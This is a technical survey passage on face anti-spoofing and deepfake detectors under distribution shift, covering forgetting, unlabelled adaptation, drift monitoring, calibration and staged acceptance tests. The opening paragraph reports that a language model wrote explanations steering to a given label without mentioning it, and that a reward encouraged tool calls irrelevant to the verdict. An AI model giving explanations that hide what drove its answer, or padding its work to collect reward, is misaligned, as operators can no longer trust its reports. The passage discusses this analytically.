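The explanations are weaker evidence than the verdicts. Gemini was given the correct label when it wrote the examples and was instructed to reach that label without mentioning the hint. The reward for using several tools also encourages calls that may contribute nothing to the verdict. An operator therefore can't assume that the evidence in an explanation led to the verdict.

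In *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, Yu and Yu (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 14,286 CelebA-Spoof pictures with written reasoning. A larger model then scored each new explanation on whether it described something visible in the picture, followed logically and used the right concepts. This score formed part of the training reward. The table gives the mean of APCER and BPCER.

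| Model | CelebA-Spoof | LCC-FASD | MSU-MFSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no written reasoning | 9.8% | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Trained on written reasoning | 3.3% | 28.8% | 43.1% |
| Then rewarded for verdict and format | 3.3% | 27.0% | 42.9% |
| Also rewarded by the judge, chosen run | 3.5% | 27.3% | 40.9% |
| The same, mean of three runs | 3.4% | 27.7% | 41.3% |

The reasoning model has a third of CLIP's error on the familiar dataset but no advantage on the two new ones. Yu and Yu argue that because every model had the same training data, model size doesn't explain the result on the familiar dataset. But their model is far larger than CLIP's image encoder, and using the same training data doesn't rule out an effect of size. A fair test would train the same model to give only a verdict.

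The judge's contribution is also uncertain. On MSU-MFSD, the three runs with the judge averaged 41.3% (standard deviation 1.2 points), and a single run without it scored 42.9%. On LCC-FASD, the run without the judge did better. Yu and Yu chose their final settings after comparing results on these same new datasets, which favours the chosen run.

An error of 41% is close to chance, yet TAR-FAS and I-FAS, also trained on CelebA-Spoof, both stay below 6% on MSU-MFSD. Yu and Yu count the model's written verdicts, which leave no threshold to adjust, while Zhang and colleagues compute their results from the underlying scores. A badly placed implicit cutoff could explain much of the gap, though the amount of training and the face cropping also differed.

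### Learning a new attack without forgetting the old ones

When a new attack appears, continuing to train a model only on examples of that attack risks the catastrophic forgetting that Guo and colleagues measured.

Suppose live faces score 1 for print texture and 0 for plastic sheen, printed photos score 4 and 0, and silicone masks score 0 and 3. The old detector flags any texture score above 2.5, so it accepts masks. A developer continues training it on live faces and masks. Because masks have less print texture than skin in this example, training can reduce the error by treating texture as a sign of a live face. A detector that flags high values of sheen minus texture would then catch every mask but accept every print, since the result is −1 for live faces, 3 for masks and −4 for prints.

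Forgetting was avoidable here. Texture plus twice the sheen equals 1 for live faces, 4 for prints and 6 for masks, so a threshold of 2.5 catches both attacks. But the new data provide no reason to choose this rule over the other one.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training set. Another keeps the updated model close to the old one by adding a penalty:

error on new data + μ · (distance from the old model)

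The model may forget what it learned earlier if the penalty's weight, μ, is too small, and it cannot learn anything new if μ is too large. Yu and Yu use such a penalty in their reinforcement learning. Doubling its weight lowered the error on the familiar dataset from 3.5% to 3.0% but raised it on MSU-MFSD from 40.9% to 42.8%. Both changes are in the expected direction, though they are not much larger than the variation between runs.

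Yermakov and colleagues list updating GenD without forgetting as an unsolved problem and note that a new kind of forgery would require complete retraining. They also report that training takes a few hours on a single graphics card. That is short enough for a developer to retrain on old and new examples together, provided the old ones are still available. Privacy rules or contracts may require a vendor to delete images of customers' faces, which would make forgetting as much a data-retention problem as a training problem.

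### Adapting to unlabelled pictures

Customers supply new pictures every day, most of them unlabelled. Adaptation methods make use of these unlabelled pictures. Some extend feature alignment to the target domain or recalculate the averages in normalisation layers. Others use self-training, which trains the detector on its own most confident labels for the pictures.

Unlabelled images can help when the shift comes from equipment, as they probably did for ALDI++ in the baggage X-ray tests. An attacker can hardly influence such a dataset, because his bag is one of many thousands.

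At a bank, an attacker can submit many pictures. The detector described earlier gives live faces a mean score of 0 and attacks a mean of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The operator recentres the scores by subtracting the mean of each batch of 50 pictures, assuming that nearly all are live. If an attacker contributes ten of the 50, the batch mean rises to 0.6 on average. Subtracting it has the same effect as raising the threshold to 2.1, which increases APCER from 6.7% to 18.4%.

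Recentring on the median limits the damage, because ten high scores move the median by only about 0.3. APCER rises to about 12% with this method. The attacker's ten fakes shift the average even if they are rejected.

A different weakness of self-training is that it can reinforce the detector's errors. If a mask fools the detector with high confidence, it is labeled "live" and used to train the next version. Similar masks then become more likely to pass and to be mislabeled. An operator can reduce this risk by adapting only to staff-supervised pictures, limiting how many come from one account, and testing each new version against a fixed set of known attacks. Those tests can't reveal a weakness to an attack that nobody has collected.

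### New conditions and new attacks compared

The table separates the two kinds of change as far as the tests allow.

| Method | New cameras, light or processing | New attacks or generators |
|---|---|---|
| Common boundary (SA-FAS) | HTER falls from 17.2% to 14.3% | Assumes similar attacks |
| Large pretrained network | About a third less error with two training datasets, no clear gain with three | Mixed results |
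| More varied data | Helps if the cameras and places vary | Helps if the attacks vary |
| Paired real and fake videos | Helps in tests that change both, by an unstated amount | Helps in tests that change both, by an unstated amount |
| Language model with image tools (TAR-FAS) | Little gain over I-FAS outside WMCA and the mask collections | Error more than halved on WMCA and the mask collections |
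| Training on labelled new attacks | Helps only with conditions in the new data | Direct remedy, with a risk of forgetting |
| Adapting to unlabelled pictures | Can help considerably | Can teach the detector to accept them |

The mixed results for pretrained networks are those of DINOFAS, DINO and FoundPAD in the tests of unseen attacks discussed earlier.

Varied data is the only method in the table that a developer can direct at either new cameras or new attacks. Training on printed photos filmed with thirty phones prepares a detector for a thirty-first phone but does little against a silicone mask. A bank whose customers are buying new phones can start with supervised pictures of live faces from those phones, which are cheap to collect. If criminals have started using a new mask, the bank needs examples of the mask, preferably filmed with several phones and alongside live faces under the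 same conditions, so that the detector learns to recognize the mask rather than the room.

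## Can an operator tell when a deployed system has stopped being reliable?

A bank can collect examples of a new mask only after somebody notices that criminals are using it, and the system itself gives little sign of that. When the software wrongly rejects a customer, the customer tries again or calls the helpline. If staff then approve the customer, they in effect label the picture as genuine, so the bank can track BPCER for each phone model. But an attacker whom the software accepts looks like any other new customer, and the bank may find out weeks later from an unpaid loan, or never.

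The number of rejections doesn't reveal the problem either. If a share π of presentations are attacks, the system rejects a share

π · (1 − APCER) + (1 − π) · BPCER

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 presentations a month, including 100 attacks, and BPCER is 1%. With an APCER of 5%, the system rejects 999 honest customers and 95 attackers, a total of 1,094. If a new mask raises APCER to 50%, the total falls to 1,049. Chance alone gives the monthly number of honest rejections a standard deviation of about 31, so a fall of 45 would probably go unnoticed. Spot checks would help little. If staff re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen accepted customers that month, the sample would have a 40% chance of including an attacker, whom they would still have to recognise.

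Statisticians have developed several tools that need no labels.

### Drift tests

A drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set from the time when the system worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number per picture, such as the detector's score:

*Z* = max over *z* of |*F*_ref(*z*) − *F*_new(*z*)|

Here *F*(*z*) is the share of pictures with a score of at most *z*. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many features at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two pictures, *k*(*x*, *x*′), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

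MMD² = mean *k* within the reference set + mean *k* within the new batch − 2 · mean *k* between the two

A third option is to train a classifier to tell new pictures from old ones. If it does better than chance on pictures it wasn't trained on, the distribution has changed.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared tests for distribution shift on handwritten digits and small photographs altered in various ways. The best method overall applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the output probabilities of an ordinary classifier. With every image altered, this method detected the shift in 64% of cases from 100 images. With one image in ten altered, it detected the shift in 25% of cases from 100 images and 66% from 10,000.

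Far fewer than one in ten of the pictures a bank receives are attacks. At the usual 5% significance level, a KS test against a very large reference set raises an alarm when *Z* exceeds about 1.36/√*n*, where *n* is the number of new pictures. Suppose bona fide scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a phone update adds 0.1 to all of them. BPCER rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but *Z* is 0.04, which is enough to raise an alarm after about 1,200 pictures.

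The test raises an alarm over a harmless change of phones but can miss a dangerous new attack. Suppose the phones stay the same and one presentation in 1,000 is a new mask. *Z* can't exceed the share of new material, so it is at most 0.001, and the test needs about 1.8 million pictures even if the masks' scores are nothing like those of live faces. If the masks' scores match those of live faces, *Z* is zero and no number of pictures is enough.

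Rabanser and colleagues found real examples of harmless shifts. Their tests easily distinguished between photographs of objects taken from opposite sides, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also detected a difference between the training and test halves of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently. They don't offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attackers.

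A drift alarm for a deepfake detector can flag the material the detector handles best. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) measured the KS distance between three detectors' scores on familiar material and their scores on 20 generators. For a detector built on the Xception network, the distance was larger for generators it detected better (a correlation of 0.96 with AUC). The correlation was −0.94 for a CLIP detector and −0.34 for an EfficientNet detector. The CLIP detector had a different reference set, which may explain part of the reversal, but the Xception and EfficientNet detectors shared one. An operator who switched from Xception to EfficientNet and kept the old alarm rule would tend to investigate the wrong batches.

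An operator can reduce alarms about harmless changes by ignoring small shifts. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a dataset-checking library, describes a test that counts at most 75 pictures however large the batch is, so that it reacts only when the average changes by about 0.2 standard deviations. Such a test cannot detect one mask in 1,000.

### Out-of-distribution scores

A few strange pictures disappear in a large batch, so DataEval recommends also scoring each picture separately. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If *z* is the picture's feature vector, and the familiar pictures have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

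*d*(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much familiar pictures vary in each direction. A change of 3 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 gives a distance of 3, but the same change in a feature with a standard deviation of 3 gives a distance of 1.

The most detailed recent test on a security detector comes from audio. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) measured how far each recording was from the genuine speech and from the known fakes in the training data. They set a distance limit for each class so that 95% of its training recordings fell within it. If a new recording fell within exactly one limit, the detector's verdict stood. If it fell within both or neither, the monitor sent it for review.

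Prokeš and colleagues tested the monitor with four detectors on three collections of recordings. One detector accepted 61.7% of the fakes in a collection recorded outside the laboratory, and adding the monitor reduced the share accepted without review to 0.02%. The monitor flagged 79.5% of all recordings in that test. Flagging the same share at random would still have let through about 13% of the fakes, so the measured distances from the training data contained useful information. But across the 12 combinations of detector and collection, the share of recordings flagged ranged from 18% to almost 100%, and in the worst case the system decided only about 0.3% of recordings on its own. Genuine speech also differed from the training data, which they think was probably due to changes in audio compression and recording conditions.

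A forger tries to make a fake look normal, which is also how to defeat this score. The monitor and the detector use the same features, so if the network gives a good mask almost the same features as a live face, the detector accepts the mask and the monitor scores it as familiar. An independent network might distinguish the two, but the operator can't know that until someone tries the mask.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

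Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates how often a classifier is wrong from how often it is unsure. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced it. Let *s*(*x*) be the classifier's confidence in its answer for picture *x*. The developer uses labelled source data to find the value *t* for which

share of source pictures with *s*(*x*) < *t* = error rate on source pictures

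and then estimates

error rate on target pictures ≈ share of target pictures with *s*(*x*) < *t*

For example, if a detector gets 5% of its source pictures wrong and its confidence is below 0.80 on 5% of all source pictures, *t* is 0.80. If its confidence is below 0.80 on 12% of this month's pictures, the estimated error rate for the month is 12%.

On new versions of ImageNet, the method's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The average error rose to between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset, when the test images showed varieties absent from training, such as unfamiliar kinds within a known group of animals. New attack types resemble this harder case. In the earlier example, a two-class detector called a silicone mask bona fide with 99.97% probability, and the method would count that as a correct answer.

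Even the best of these results is too coarse for security. If one presentation in 1,000 is an attack and the detector starts missing every attack, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose the operator knows exactly both the source distribution, *p*_S(*x*, *y*), and the distribution of new pictures, *p*_T(*x*). The operator can still determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new pictures only if these distributions and the assumptions about the shift allow just one possible *p*_T(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the picture.

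An invented case shows why. A detector rejects blurry pictures and accepts sharp ones. Among 1,000 source pictures, 450 of the 500 attacks are blurry, and so are 150 of the 500 live faces. The detector is wrong 200 times, or 20%. In use, 360 of every 1,000 pictures are blurry. The operator can explain this in two ways:

| Out of 1,000 new pictures | If it is covariate shift | If it is label shift |
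|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 350 | 100 |
| Attacks accepted | 80 | 10 |
| Live faces rejected | 90 | 270 |
| Error rate | 17% | 28% |

Under covariate shift, 75% of blurry pictures and 12.5% of sharp ones are still attacks. Under label shift, 90% of attacks and 30% of live faces are still blurry, so attacks must have become rarer. The unlabelled pictures are identical in both cases, yet the detector has improved in one and become worse in the other.

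An unseen attack makes reliability even harder to judge. A new mask has no counterpart in the source data and doesn't look like the old attacks, so neither assumption holds, and both calculations can make the system look reliable when it isn't.

More recent methods are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data change, its monitor detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's expected loss too far, and limits the probability of a false alarm. Expected loss is the right quantity to monitor, as long as missed attacks have enough weight that a handful of them would raise it noticeably.

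### Calibration under shift

Many operators treat a detector's score as a probability. The score is calibrated if, among all pictures with a score of 90%, about 90% are attacks. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* pictures into groups *B*₁ to *B*_M by score and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ|/*N*) · |share of attacks in *B*ₘ − mean score in *B*ₘ|

Label shift alone can spoil a detector's calibration. If a developer calibrates the detector on data in which half the images are attacks, a score of 90% means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. At a gate where one image in 1,000 is an attack, the odds for the same image are 9 × 1/999, so the true probability is about 0.9%.

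Calibration also gets worse on new kinds of forgery. Biswas adjusted Xception's scores using six familiar face-swap generators, then applied the same adjustment to new frames from all 21 generators in the test. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.03 on the five generators that Xception detected best (AUC above 0.85), all among the familiar six, and 0.45 on the five it hardly detected (AUC below 0.60), none of which had been used for the adjustment. Farooq, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning*, likewise describe detectors built on large pretrained models as often overconfident on unfamiliar manipulations. They estimate uncertainty from disagreement between several kinds of evidence and report better calibration. Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that their product's calibration gets substantially worse on heavily manipulated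 or recompressed media.

Repairing calibration takes few labels. With about 100 labelled frames per generator, Biswas reduced the typical ECE to between 0.03 and 0.05. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) also corrects scores with a few labelled target images, or with none if the scores meet an extra assumption about their distribution. But a calibrated detector can still be useless. On images from the generator PixArt, Xception ranked fakes slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.43. Recalibration with labels reduced its ECE from 0.58 to 0.02, but the new scores reflected only how common fakes were and still didn't separate them from real pictures.

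ECE is easy to miscalculate. Biswas withdrew several findings from an earlier version of the paper because a common way of sorting tied scores had produced an ECE of 0.27 for predictions whose true ECE was 0.008.

For batches without labels, Biswas recommends entropy, which is highest when a detector's scores are close to 50%. Average entropy separated the 14 generators with poor calibration from the other seven with an AUC of 0.99. However, each batch came from a single generator and was about 83% fake, whereas a website receives a mixture of mostly genuine pictures. Entropy was also only weakly related to detection accuracy for EfficientNet. DataEval warns that entropy misses confident errors. The silicone mask at 99.97% has a lower entropy than a typical live face at 98.2%, so many such masks would lower the average entropy and make the system look more certain.

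### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A detector can abstain and leave the decision to a member of staff. Let *p* be the probability that a presentation is an attack. Accepting it has an expected cost of *p* · *c*₁ and rejecting it one of (1 − *p*) · *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are again the costs of a missed attack and a wrongly rejected customer. If a review costs *r* and the reviewer is reliable, the operator should refer the case when

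*r* < min[*p* · *c*₁, (1 − *p*) · *c*₂]

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) optimises the thresholds for sending cases to a human reviewer. The rule depends on an accurate *p*, the estimated probability that an input is an attack, and distribution shift can make that estimate wrong. If the system gives a mask a *p* of 0.03%, the mask is accepted without review unless *c*₁, the cost of missing an attack, is more than about 3,300 times the cost of a review.

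Abstention helped only moderately in Biswas's tests. Xception misclassified 33.4% of all frames. Withholding its least confident 10% of predictions lowered the error rate on the rest to 31.7%, and withholding 60% lowered it to 20.6%. When the same share was withheld in whole batches, chosen by the spread of their scores, the error rate fell to 15.3%. This method requires knowing which frames come from the same source, which a careful attacker would hide.

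Suppose a bank handles 10,000 applications a day and refers 5% of them, or 500, to staff. Reviewing each one takes four minutes, so the day's referrals take 33 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Ten of the day's applications are attacks, and the software alone would accept two of them. Staff recognise 80% of the attacks they see.

| How the bank selects the 500 | Otherwise-accepted attacks among them | Stopped by staff | Cost per extra attack stopped |
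|---|---|---|---|
| The score singles out half of these attacks | 1 a day | 0.8 a day | $1,250 |
| These attacks look as usual as live faces | 0.1 a day | 0.08 a day | $12,500 |

Paying for review also helps honest customers whom the software would have rejected, which may be worth more to the bank than stopping the extra attacks. But the workload is unstable. If a new phone raised the referral rate to 18%, the lowest rate in the speech tests, the bank would need 120 hours of review a day. Many operators would then loosen the limit, just when the system was working in unfamiliar conditions.

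### A local acceptance test

There is very little evidence that any of these monitors works in a vision security system. Biswas analysed stored images offline. Prokeš and colleagues analysed stored recordings, and they call drift monitoring for speech detectors largely unexplored. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a monitor in daily use on face checks, baggage scanners or weapon cameras and compared its alarms with known attacks. To measure APCER, an operator has to stage some attacks.

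The test starts with bona fide data from where the system is used. A bank could confirm customers' identities by other means, collect 2,000 selfies taken on the phones and in the lighting those customers normally use, and set the threshold so that the software rejects 20 of the selfies. The true BPCER is then probably between 0.6% and 1.5%.

A laboratory score can't replace this step, as a study from outside the security field shows. In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors at Amazon to find damaged lift forks. The detectors' mean average precision in the laboratory ranged only from 94.9% to 96.1%, but their false-alarm rates on 1,089 images from a working warehouse were 7%, 37% and 97%. For each detector, the reported accuracy is exactly 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so the warehouse images probably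 showed no damaged forks, in which case the test could not measure how often the detectors missed damage.

A threshold set on bona fide data alone has the same limitation, because it fixes BPCER but not APCER. The blurring camera in the earlier table raises APCER from 6.7% to 50% but leaves BPCER at 6.7% and the bona fide scores unchanged.

The operator therefore also needs staged attacks of several types, such as prints, screens, paper masks and silicone masks, with more than one specimen of each. The operator should report results separately for each combination of attack and condition, because an average can hide the fact that one attack nearly always works on a particular phone. Four attack types, three phones and two light levels give 24 combinations. Testing each one 30 times takes 720 presentations, which a small team could manage in a week or two. By the rule of three, a combination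 with no misses in 30 presentations could still have a true miss rate of 10%, so a test of this size finds serious weaknesses but can't confirm a low error rate.

The developer should not have access to the attack set, because it could train on those attacks. After the test, the operator can give the developer the failures to learn from, as long as the operator makes new specimens for the next round. The threshold has to stay at the value chosen using the bona fide data. If the operator changes the threshold after seeing the attack results, it needs to measure both error rates again on fresh data.

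The operator needs to repeat the test whenever the camera or software changes. For a software update, the operator can run the stored pictures through the new version on the same day and compare the scores one by one. A new phone or scanner requires new pictures, both of attacks and of live faces or harmless bags. Despite their weaknesses, drift tests can reveal a change that nobody announced, such as a phone update that sharpens every selfie. A drift alarm doesn't show whether the change did harm, but it gives the operator a reason to repeat the test.

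Between full tests, staff can present a few attacks to the live system without warning the people who run it. Airports test human screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. These tests cover only attacks that the testers have thought of and can make. But if the bank in the first example staged 20 attacks a month with the new mask, its system would miss ten on average, compared with one at an APCER of 5%.
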